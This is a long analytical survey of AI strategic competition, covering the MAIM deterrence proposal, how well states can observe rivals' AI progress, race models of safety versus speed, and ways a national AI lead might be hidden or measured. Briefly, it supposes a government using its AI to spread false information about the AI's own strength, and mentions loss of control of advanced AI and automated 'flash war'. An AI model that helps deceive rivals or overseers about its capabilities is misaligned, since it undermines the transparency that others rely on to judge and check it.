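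*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a national strategy based on resilience. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop ways of countering AI-enabled weapons, rather than concentrate on winning the race or slowing it down. But resilience can discourage an attack only if the rival knows about it. If the rival still believes s is 0.5, spare data centers may limit the damage but won't prevent the attack. Denial therefore requires a leader to hide where its vulnerable points are while showing that it could survive losing some of them.

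The threat of punishment raises C. In the example, raising it from 20 to 35 would stop the rival even when p was 0.6. The leader has to make its threat known but can keep its models secret. Mueller doubts that a threat to damage the rival's AI in return would be enough, because a state that was losing the race might accept that exchange. A threat of much heavier retaliation is hard to believe if the attack is small. Such a threat also does little to deter an attacker that expects to remain anonymous, so the leader benefits from being able to trace sabotage and from letting its rival know that it can.

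Reassurance mostly lowers L, by making life under the leader's advantage look less dangerous. If p is 0.6, lowering L from 100 to 60 would reduce the expected benefit of attacking from 30 to 18, just below the cost. Mueller argues that Japan started a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI might feel much the same. The United States could reassure them by opening parts of its program to scrutiny, exchanging technology, or even deliberately leaving its AI infrastructure vulnerable, an idea associated with MAIM. Rewards work best if they continue only while the rival cooperates. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly, so a rival that already distrusts the leader will look for evidence that confirms its suspicions.

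Denial and reassurance can therefore require opposite policies. Foreign inspectors who tour a data center to confirm that it isn't developing weapons may also see where its power and cooling systems are. If their visit lowers L to 60 but raises s from 0.5 to 0.9, then at a p of 0.6 the expected benefit of attacking rises slightly, from 30 to about 32. The result would be different if the inspectors could confirm the absence of weapons work without seeing the building.

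Mueller points out that some protective measures, including many kinds of resilience and better ways of tracing attacks, threaten nobody. A leader can advertise these without revealing how its models work. But lowering s doesn't make the rival less afraid of the leader. A government that still believes it will lose everything, and can no longer prevent that by attacking data centers, may build more nuclear weapons instead.

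## Does deterrence by threatened sabotage need rivals to see each other's progress?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of a preventive attack could itself keep the peace, provided that every government took it seriously in advance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They named their regime mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stalemate in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MAIM, a state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

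### The regime and its ladder

The argument is that a rival has reason to fear superintelligence whether or not the leader can control it. A leader that kept control would have the rival at its mercy, and if it lost control, everyone might be at the mercy of the AI. The rival can therefore decide that it must act without knowing which will happen. It can also act, because frontier models need enormous data centers that are hard to hide and that companies protect badly. A leader that understands this should expect a bid for superintelligence to fail, and so should not make one.

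The clearest example of a bid is what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their own successors with almost no human involvement. A lead of a few months could then quickly become a decisive strategic advantage.

Under the proposal, rivals would respond along an escalation ladder that begins with espionage and rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, and physical attacks on data centers to hostilities beyond AI. Starting with milder measures gives the leader a chance to back down and lets the rival find out whether those measures are enough. Unlike MAD, MAIM has the rival act first instead of retaliating. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

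Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as both a proposal and a description of the current situation. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article for TIME, they made the weaker, more defensible claim that they expect MAIM to become the default. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), asked why nobody had yet observed states threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects, apart from export controls. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI.) One possible answer is that a victim of covert sabotage might keep quiet about it.

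For the regime to work well, rivals need to tell a bid for dominance from a data center that runs chatbots. Spies would do much of this at first, but the threat of sabotage would also give each state leverage to demand inspections. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare these inspections to the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, under which governments let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory to photograph military sites. They also suggest that AI systems might one day inspect data centers and report only whether the work inside broke the rules. They want states to build data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. They oppose a secret government project to build superintelligence, partly because they think rivals would notice it and treat it as the start of a bid for dominance.

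If the rival can see that no bid is under way, it has less reason to attack, so both states are safer when the leader's work is visible. But a leader that wants to win does better if its rival sees nothing until it is too late. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, calls the rewards for secrecy and for breaking the deals "immense." Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, describe how a leader that rejected MAIM could threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage, harden its data centers and deliberately make it hard for the rival to judge how far its AI had got. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits.

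### What a rival can see

Jason Ross Arnold thinks supporters of deterrence by threatened sabotage underestimate how hard it is to monitor a rival's AI, and he describes four obstacles in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

Chips and data centers are the easiest things to watch, but they may not show how much progress a rival has made. New algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data may matter just as much, as DeepSeek's success with modest hardware suggested in January 2025. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud computing service. The same analysts might overlook a new model design that really did put China ahead.

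AI may also advance faster than intelligence agencies can report on it. If a breakthrough leads to superintelligence within days, a rival will have no time to confirm what it has learned and escalate gradually. Even if no such jump happens, fear of one may lead each government to conclude that it should attack first, because it expects the other to attack once it suspects a breakthrough.

A state monitoring its rival would also have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some spread over several sites. He thinks American companies are easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones, though many Chinese companies publish their models. If he is right, one government would see less of its rival's progress than the other would, and so would have more reason to fear the worst.

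Finally, spying can itself cause a confrontation. A spy who learns how close a laboratory is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it. When the leader catches a spy, it can't easily tell whether the spy was sent to monitor its progress or to steal its methods, and it has good reason to assume theft every time.

These obstacles exist even if nobody lies. Arnold adds that a government might spread false information to make its AI look weaker than it is, perhaps with the AI's help. This would be rational for a state that wanted to avoid sabotage, and would also help it win. But it would make the regime less stable, especially if the rival discovered the deception.

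Two governments may draw different conclusions even from honest information. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two states could examine the same models, disagree about the balance of power and go to war, each expecting to win. Better access to a rival's laboratories would therefore remove only some of the uncertainty.

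### When the alarm is wrong

Even a fairly good intelligence agency could be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose that in any given year there is a 5% chance that the leader is making a bid for dominance. The rival's agency detects 80% of real bids but raises a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Over 1,000 such years, the leader would make 50 bids and the agency would catch 40 of them. It would also raise 95 false alarms in the other 950 years, so only 40 of its 135 alarms, or about 30%, would be right.

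| Situation | Bids detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right | Chance of a bid when there is no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 80% | 10% | 30% | 1.2% |
| The agency misses nothing | 100% | 10% | 34% | 0% |
| The agency raises fewer false alarms | 80% | 1% | 81% | 1.1% |
| The leader hides its bids | 40% | 10% | 17% | 3.4% |

Catching every bid would barely make the alarms more reliable, because most alarms come from the many years in which no bid is under way. The rival gains far more from ruling out innocent explanations. Inspections might help, since an inspector who visits Arnold's stockpile of chips can see whether the chips are running a cloud service. The agency could also wait for a second alarm. If the two alarms were independent, they would be right 77% of the time. But two alarms set off by the same shipment of chips aren't independent, and waiting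 is dangerous if AI is advancing quickly.

Whether a rival attacks on an alarm that is right only 30% of the time depends on how much it would lose by attacking. By the rule in the previous section, with the same numbers, a rival that would lose 20 needs to be at least 40% sure, so it would wait. A rival that could act anonymously and lose only 5 needs to be at least 10% sure, so it would attack, even though seven in ten such alarms are false. The lower steps of the ladder are therefore the ones a rival is most likely to take by mistake.

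The leader's incentives depend on the same two error rates. Suppose a leader that holds back gets 50, one that completes a bid gets 100, and one that is sabotaged gets 10. If the rival acts on every alarm, holding back is worth 46 on average, because the leader is sabotaged anyway one time in ten. With an 80% chance of detection, a bid is worth only 28 on average, so the leader holds back. If hiding cuts the chance of detection to 40%, a bid is worth 64, and the leader goes ahead. In this example, the threat of sabotage deters a bid only when the rival can detect more than 60% of bids.

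False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a leader that expects sabotage whatever it does has little reason to hold back. If the rival raised a false alarm in half of the years when the leader held back, holding back would be worth only 30 to the leader, barely more than a bid that the rival would probably catch.

### Would the threat make a leader stop?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published within days of the original proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that threatened sabotage would deter a state, because a state that stopped its program to avoid sabotage would lose roughly what the sabotage would have destroyed. It might as well continue and hope. Abecassis added that sabotage would probably delay a project rather than end it. He notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have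 reached. In exercises he had seen, with players acting as the United States and China, both sides often covertly sabotaged each other's AI, and both kept advancing, but more slowly.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping anyone. If rivals tie their threats to especially dangerous methods, such as an intelligence recursion, a determined state has a reason to choose safer methods. It must also spend money and effort protecting its data centers, which slows its research. Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe a state would continue regardless of the consequences if it expected a strong response.

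This reply is most convincing about delay. If the leader is only six to nine months ahead, as Sacks estimated, a six-month delay could remove most of its advantage even if the project survived. The delay would help the rival less if the leader could delay the rival equally.

The RAND researchers also questioned whether either state could carry out the threat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates the objection that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Nor would the threat work on a state that reached superintelligence before the attack, since it could then block the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that today's AI industry is easy to disrupt because its data centers are too large and hot to hide underground easily, its security is lax, and its supply of advanced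 chips depends on a few fragile links. They say that protecting all of this would take so much time and effort that any state attempting it would become less competitive.

But carrying out the threat could bring retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States said in its 2018 nuclear policy that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If Chinese leaders believed this, they might prefer the uncertain danger of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM, unlike MAD, doesn't require the target to know who sabotaged it. Anonymous sabotage would lower the risk of retaliation. But it is hard to reconcile with their claim that early sabotage can warn the leader that it has crossed a line, because a company that can't tell sabotage from an ordinary technical failure won't know it has been warned.

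### Where is the line?

Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI development has no event as easy to recognize as a nuclear attack, so a leader could advance in small steps, none large enough to justify a war. They list clear red lines and clear visibility among seven conditions that made MAD work and that MAIM lacks or may lack. Abecassis uses a different list of seven conditions, drawn from research on deterrence in general, and concludes that MAIM's main weakness is the lack of a line that rivals can monitor. Foreign governments have to judge a model from a distance, when even its developers can't predict exactly what it will do and often find ways to improve it after training.

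Abecassis also finds the argument circular. A state is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening to sabotage its rival for crossing a line. But without inspections it can't tell whether the rival has crossed it, so the threat has little force. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would be close to blackmail, which Abecassis notes states have reason to resist.

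Hendrycks and Khoja argue that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line. They say that most projections have it taking months or years, which would leave time to respond, rather than the days or weeks that Abecassis warned it might take. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have said that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a destructive enough cyberattack, without saying how destructive, and no country has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Governments could start with vague lines and clarify them through talks.

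The comparison with the power grid supports only part of their case. Everyone would notice a national blackout, even without agreeing beforehand how bad it had to be, but a laboratory could automate its research without anyone outside noticing. The line is also becoming harder to place. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the early stages of the process may already be visible in the work that AI coding agents do for AI companies. Many small steps separate an engineer who uses such agents from a laboratory that runs without engineers, and a rival would have to decide which of them justified an attack.

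Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states begin with what their spies can find out. They expect the resulting pressure to lead to inspections, which would then allow more precise agreements. This could work if the spies were good enough at the start, but it fails if the leader has already become good at hiding its progress.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Rivals can see these more easily, so false alarms would be rarer, but states would also give up some useful, harmless AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that better transparency could help states enforce earlier lines, so they disagree with Abecassis less about such lines than about whether MAIM would work in the meantime.

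### Does MAIM cause the danger or only describe it?

Rehman and colleagues warned that rivals would watch each other with near paranoia, creating a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring. They argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments even if no one had proposed an escalation ladder. They also reject the RAND researchers' description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive." In their view, the state that seeks total dominance is the aggressor, and sabotage is self-defense.

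MAIM's proponents are right that the danger doesn't depend on their proposal, since the rival in the false-alarm example might attack even if it had never heard of MAIM. But a public doctrine could still make a mistaken attack more likely. A government that has promised to sabotage any bid for AI dominance will look weak if it ignores an alarm, even one that is probably false.

Mowshowitz argues that for MAIM to work, each state must also be confident that at least one rival takes superintelligence seriously and would act to stop it. North Korea's nuclear program gives some reason to doubt that rivals would act, since the country correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it from building the weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think that intelligence agencies and cyber commands will prepare for sabotage anyway, because their job already includes spying on rivals and planning to disrupt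 their technology. That makes preparation likely, but political leaders would still have to approve an attack.

Oscar Delaney, Wildeford's co-author, later tried to estimate how likely MAIM is to operate. Writing for IAPS, Delaney divided the argument into three premises, taking the United States as the leader:

| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
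| If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If both are true, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25%. All three are one analyst's judgments. Adding ten percentage points to each raises the result to 39%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 15%. The first estimate relies partly on Delaney's belief that American companies can't keep Chinese spies from following their progress. If American secrecy improved enough to cut that estimate to 40%, the result would be about 14%. Delaney also notes that if Washington expected China to attack and expected to give way, its best policy might be not to race "visibly." That leaves open a secret race. Delaney regards secret racing as a danger even after a MAIM regime has formed, unless each side can verify what the other is doing.

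The 25% is an estimate of how likely MAIM is to happen. Delaney thinks that whether MAIM is desirable depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how hard it is to make superintelligence safe, and how much one minds sharing the future with the other state.

### Should the leader let its rival spy?

Delaney concludes that those who do want MAIM should advise AI companies not to aim for the highest of the five security levels that RAND researchers defined in 2024, which is meant to withstand the most determined operations of the most capable states. Rivals could then see into the leader's projects and rely on cyberattacks if they became alarmed, so they would be less likely to turn to missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects became very resistant to covert sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile attacks, which they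 consider dangerously unstable.

Barnett and Scher (2025) say in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that, for threatened sabotage to deter rivals, security must be strong enough to keep models from criminals and terrorists but weak enough for states to watch and sabotage one another. That range may be narrow, and it would move as attackers improved. In 2017, hacking tools that an American intelligence agency had kept for its own use were leaked, and others soon used one of them in an attack that disrupted hospitals in Britain. If an AI company left a weakness for China to exploit, Russia and North Korea could exploit it too, and eventually perhaps so could criminals with better AI of their own.

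The leader would also give away much of its lead. A spy who can see how capable a model is may also be able to copy its weights. One defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggested that stealing the weights is itself a way to restore the balance. This may be true for the rival, but the leader would have paid for both sides' research. Allowing such theft also conflicts with another part of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which calls for tight protection of model weights so that they don't spread to terrorists.

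Analysts disagree most sharply about what better protection would mean. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state that hardens its AI projects and refuses inspection confirms its hostile intentions. Mazarr, like Frelinger and Mueller, thinks resilience would help keep the peace, and he recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities. He would also have states formally promise not to attack each other's AI, while leaving each free to keep advancing. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would offer total dominance. If he is right, a rival has little to fear from a well-protected laboratory, but the same protection would look like preparation for a bid for dominance if Hendrycks and Khoja are right about a rapid recursion. Under Mazarr's plan, each state would also try to learn as much as possible about the other's AI while hiding part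 of its own, so one state's success at hiding would limit what the other could learn.

A leader could instead try to show that it wouldn't abuse its power. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states can't trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, object that this overlooks that states might build trust deliberately. They accept that promises would hardly reassure a rival certain that the leader would become dominant, because of the commitment problem, and add that a later government might have different aims. But in practice, a rival would probably be unsure whether dominance was possible, whether the leader would achieve it and whether it would use that dominance to destroy other states. A modest increase in trust might then be enough to prevent an attack. The rival would need to see how the leader controlled the use of its AI,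 which is different from seeing how advanced the AI was.

Weak security is a poor way to provide either kind of information. A leader could leave one laboratory easy to enter and do its most advanced work in another, so the rival's spies would report accurately on what they saw but miss that work. A rival that suspected this would discount whatever its spies found. Agreed inspections could also miss a hidden site, but they would at least let the leader limit what outsiders learned, because an agreement can restrict inspectors to a single question, while spies take whatever is useful.

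## Does knowing who is ahead make a race safer?

An AI race can end badly even if nobody attacks. A developer that fears coming second may skip tests and use a system it can't control, and the resulting accident could hurt the winner as much as the loser. The case for revealing a lead therefore depends partly on whether knowing about it makes each side more or less careful.

### A race in which caution costs speed

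*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this problem with a simple model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

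A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and its AI works, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity," which measures how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The model compares three conditions. With no information, teams don't even know their own capability. This can happen when a laboratory knows how many chips it has but not how hard the problem is. With private information, each team knows only its own capability. With public information, every team knows everyone's.

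When information is public, the leader's safety depends on how close the second team is. Suppose the leader is 0.4 ahead and enmity is 0.8. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7, the second team could overtake it by dropping its own safety to just under 0.3. Winning would be worth almost 0.3 to the second team, while losing would be worth 0.14 (0.2 times 0.7). So the leader has to cut its safety to 0.5, where the second team gets 0.1 whether it wins or loses and gains nothing by overtaking. In general, the leader's safety equals the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the gap were only 0.1, the leader's safety would fall to about 0.13.

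With private information, the weakest teams take the most risk, because they probably won't win if they are careful and so give up little by being careless. With no information, each of two teams thinks it has an even chance of winning, so it is reluctant to endanger a victory it may well get.

For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
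|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows, but public information is the most dangerous condition in the first row and private information is the most dangerous in the second. With private information, the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak, whereas with public information the teams only have to be close in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly, both teams fall in the bottom quarter of the range in one race out of 16, but the gap between them is less than a quarter of the range in seven out of 16. Public information therefore looks worse when capabilities vary widely.

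Armstrong and colleagues concluded that outsiders might encourage teams to share information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it secret otherwise. They added that secrecy can also destroy the trust teams would need to agree to slow down.

### How much does a small lead matter?

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Research is usually less predictable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the model but gave the weaker side a chance. Two states each have a capability x and choose a safety level s, which leaves them with a performance of k = x − s. The first state's chance of winning is

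e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the constant of about 2.718, and m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.4 in k wins 69% of the time if m is 2, and 98% if m is 10. If m is 0, each state is equally likely to win. If m is infinite, the model is the same as the earlier one.

Decisiveness (m) determines how much a state gains by lowering its safety. Suppose two equally capable states both have a safety level of 0.8 and an enmity of 0.9. Each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.44. If m is 2 and one state lowers its safety to 0.7, its chance of winning rises to 55% but its expected payoff falls to 0.42. If m is 10, the same change raises its chance to 73% and its payoff to 0.53, so it cuts safety. Its rival has the same incentive, and both keep cutting until neither gains from another cut.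 If equal states know they are equal, they stop at a safety level of 2 / (m × enmity), capped at 1. With an enmity of 0.9, they take full precautions when m is 2, but their safety falls to 0.22 when m is 10.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers must search through many ideas to find one that works, and high when they are improving a known technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and the United States hurried to build one, though much of the hurry was because it was at war by then.

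*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a later model of two countries choosing between a race and a moratorium, uses the same curve. It divides the leader's advantage by a measure of technological uncertainty, so more uncertainty has the same effect as a lower m. By this reasoning, an AI race is highly decisive if progress comes mainly from adding computing power to known methods and less decisive if it depends on new ideas, but nobody has measured m for AI.

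### When disclosure calms a race

Revealing capabilities has two opposing effects in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety to get ahead. Solving the model with public information and an enmity of 0.9 gives these chances of disaster:

| Decisiveness (m) | Equal rivals | Rivals 1 apart in capability |
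|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 5% |
| 5 | 56% | 10% |
| 10 | 78% | 9% |

When m is 5 or 10, a close race is far more dangerous than a lopsided one, but almost all the extra caution in the lopsided race comes from the leader. When m is 5, the leader takes full precautions, while the follower chooses a safety level of 0.34, lower than the 0.44 it would choose in an equal race. The risk is low only because such a follower seldom wins. When m is 2, the lopsided race is more dangerous than the close one because the follower is careless.

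This suggests that the most useful information may be what the leader learns about the follower. A leader has little reason to slow down if it publishes its own results but can't tell how far behind its rival is. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But a leader may not slow down even when it knows its rival is behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's judgment that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

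They also prove that with no information or private information, more decisive races are always more dangerous, unless the risk is zero. For public information, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is more dangerous than one decided almost by luck. They also prove that having no information is always at least as safe as having private information. Whether public information is safer than private information depends on m.

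In the main example, the maximum capability is 1.44, enmity is 0.9, and m sets how reliably a lead in performance wins the race. Public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. At an m of 6, a lead of 0.4 wins about 92% of the time, so private information is safer in this example only if fairly small leads nearly always win. As m falls, close rivals that know they are close quickly become more careful, because cutting corners gains them less. Under private information, weak states don't know whom they are facing, so they keep taking risks, and luck lets them win more often.

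The threshold of 6 applies only to those values of capability and enmity. Even above it, openness may add little risk. With the same values and infinite m, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49% in both conditions. The American lead in public AI models is a few months by most measures, but there is no way to convert months into the units used in the formulas.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which either the winner or the loser can cause a disaster, as could happen in AI if both states tested dangerous systems. These races are more dangerous in all three conditions, because each state bears the full disadvantage of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit.

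The historical examples fit the model loosely. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without starting a race. Sputnik revealed a small Soviet lead, Khrushchev's missile boasts suggested a large one without proof, and the United States raced in response to both. But most countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty know they are far behind the nuclear powers and don't try to catch up. These examples mostly show whether states raced, whereas the model is about whether racing states neglect safety. Sputnik and the missile boasts also involved the same two countries in the same years, so their effects are hard to separate.

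### What the models leave out

A leader cannot choose what to reveal in either model. When information is public, both sides' capabilities are known, but a leader acting alone can reveal only its own.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models disclosure by one side. A laboratory discovers a dangerous capability in its AI and can warn the people who would defend against it. The warning includes no technical details, but a rival may infer from it that the laboratory is advanced and speed up its own work. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they keep quiet more often. In Ding's numerical example, which includes a moderate outside reward for reporting, advanced laboratories report 18% of their dangerous findings and the others report 28%. The rival speeds up after 61% of the warnings, but the defenders' precautions still reduce the risk of an accident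 slightly more than the rival's haste increases it. A larger reward leads to more warnings, but the rival then always speeds up, and an accident becomes more likely than with no warnings at all.

In this model, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk of an accident if laboratories get no outside reward, because a laboratory issues a warning only when it expects the benefit of the precautions to outweigh the harm from the rival's haste. Ding also assumes that the rival can still catch up. If the lead were too large to close, news of it would discourage the rival. One-sided disclosure is therefore riskiest when the lead is small, which is also when public information is most dangerous in a decisive race.

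The case for openness is stronger when a model lets the race unfold over time. In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, each side chooses its safety level once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of the safety research. If the risk of disaster is then low, the firms can't sustain an agreement to hold back. If it is high enough, they can sustain one even when each hides its latest work for a long time. At intermediate levels of risk, they can do so only if hidden progress comes to light soon enough.

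The delay rewards cheating. If firms advance at half their top speed while doing safety research, a firm that secretly races for six months gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Even in their model, though, openness makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two firms that both expect a race will still race.

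The race models treat a large, visible lead as fairly safe, but that is also when a rival has most reason to launch a preventive attack. The models also hold each side's capability fixed. If a follower learns something useful from what the leader reveals, the gap shrinks and a decisive race becomes more dangerous. Budgets are fixed too, so the models leave out the possibility that a rival responds to a display by spending more, as the United States did after Sputnik, or by giving up.

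The models also leave out lying. If states often bluff, their rivals will ignore what they say, and the race will return to private information, which is worse than public information when decisiveness (m) is low and may be better when it is high. A lie that rivals believe can do more damage. A leader that understates its lead to avoid an attack might convince its rival that the race is close, and so encourage it to cut safety.

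Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that m can change during a race and that states may disagree about it. If m rises as a technology matures, disclosure helps most in the early years and is most dangerous near the end. By then, though, the information a leader revealed early may be out of date.

### Ambiguity or speed?

Two chapters in the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about what makes a race dangerous. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell what their rivals' systems can do. Similar uncertainty about nuclear weapons contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. Slow, secretive AI development would prolong the uncertainty, so Kreps would prefer faster progress that rivals could follow through published tests and the size of data centers. Once AGI existed,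 she argues, governments could use it to predict, for example, how a rival would interpret a blockade. Kreps accepts that a state that opened up alone might put itself at a disadvantage, and suggests moving towards openness in small steps that the other side can verify.

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks speed is the danger. In 2023 companies sometimes held new models back for months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers only a few days or weeks to examine them. He concedes that better-organized testing explains part of the change, but points out that companies kept releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage's examples of possible disasters include a "flash war," in which automated weapons escalate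 a conflict before humans can intervene, and people losing control of an advanced AI system.

Kreps and Brundage are partly describing races of different lengths. Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would make the ambiguous period very long. Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. The leaders of AI companies now seem closer to Brundage's view. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and according to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already ahead.

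The race models support Kreps on openness when progress is highly uncertain, because m is then low, but they don't support going faster. A close and decisive race is most likely to end in an accident when it is fast and everyone can see who is ahead. *Against racing to AGI* rejects racing but describes a better argument for speed, which is that researchers may need more capable AI to learn how to make it safe, both to study and to help with the research. This argument requires only that safety researchers have access to the strongest models, not that rival governments know about them.

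Brundage doesn't defend secrecy either, and proposes common safety standards, with outside checks on how companies and governments use their largest computers. The collection's editors identify a more important problem for Kreps, which is that competitive pressure may itself make companies and governments less open. If it does, speeding up the race would add to the ambiguity that Kreps wants to end.

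## Can a national AI lead be kept secret?

A state that wants to hide its AI lead has four secrets to protect: that a project exists, how large it is, how capable its models are, and how its researchers made them. These leak in different ways. A rival can photograph a data center without learning anything about the models inside, and an engineer can take a training method to a new employer without knowing how many chips the old one had.

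### Hiding a project's existence

A government could not hide the existence of Anthropic or Moonshot, which sell their models to the public, but it could try to hide a new laboratory or a team inside a well-known company.

A new laboratory has to recruit people who have trained frontier models. If twenty of them resign in the same month and stop publishing, their former colleagues may guess why, as Flerov did when American physicists stopped publishing on fission. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that spies, whistleblowers and careless talk can also reveal a project, and estimates that governments could be using such human sources within a year. Splitting the work among many small sites would make it harder to see from above, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) points out that a very dispersed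 project would probably need many accomplices, any of whom might talk.

Nuclear history shows that outsiders can find secret programs. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) counts four major secret efforts that have come to light since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Its model assumes a rate of secret attempts consistent with a detection probability of about 90%, the figure in International Atomic Energy Agency assessments. The true detection rate is unknown because nobody can count the programs that stayed hidden. Inspectors would have less evidence of a secret AI project, because it uses the same chips as a chatbot, whereas uranium enrichment leaves physical traces that have few innocent explanations.

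A secret team inside a known company is much harder to find than a new laboratory, because the company's chips, researchers and electricity bills already have an ordinary explanation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden research, and treats covert projects separately from declared organizations that might break the rules. Without an agreement, a rival has no right to use the more intrusive methods on either group.

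### Measuring a project from above

Outsiders can learn a lot about an AI project's size without spies. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find data centers through news reports, company announcements, permits and satellite images. AI chips produce so much heat that most modern AI data centers have large fans or cooling towers outside or on the roof. The researchers count these cooling units, estimate how much heat each one can remove, and work out how much power the computers inside could use. They infer from chip sales which chips a site holds, then divide the power by what each chip needs to estimate the number of chips. Finally, they convert that number into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work.

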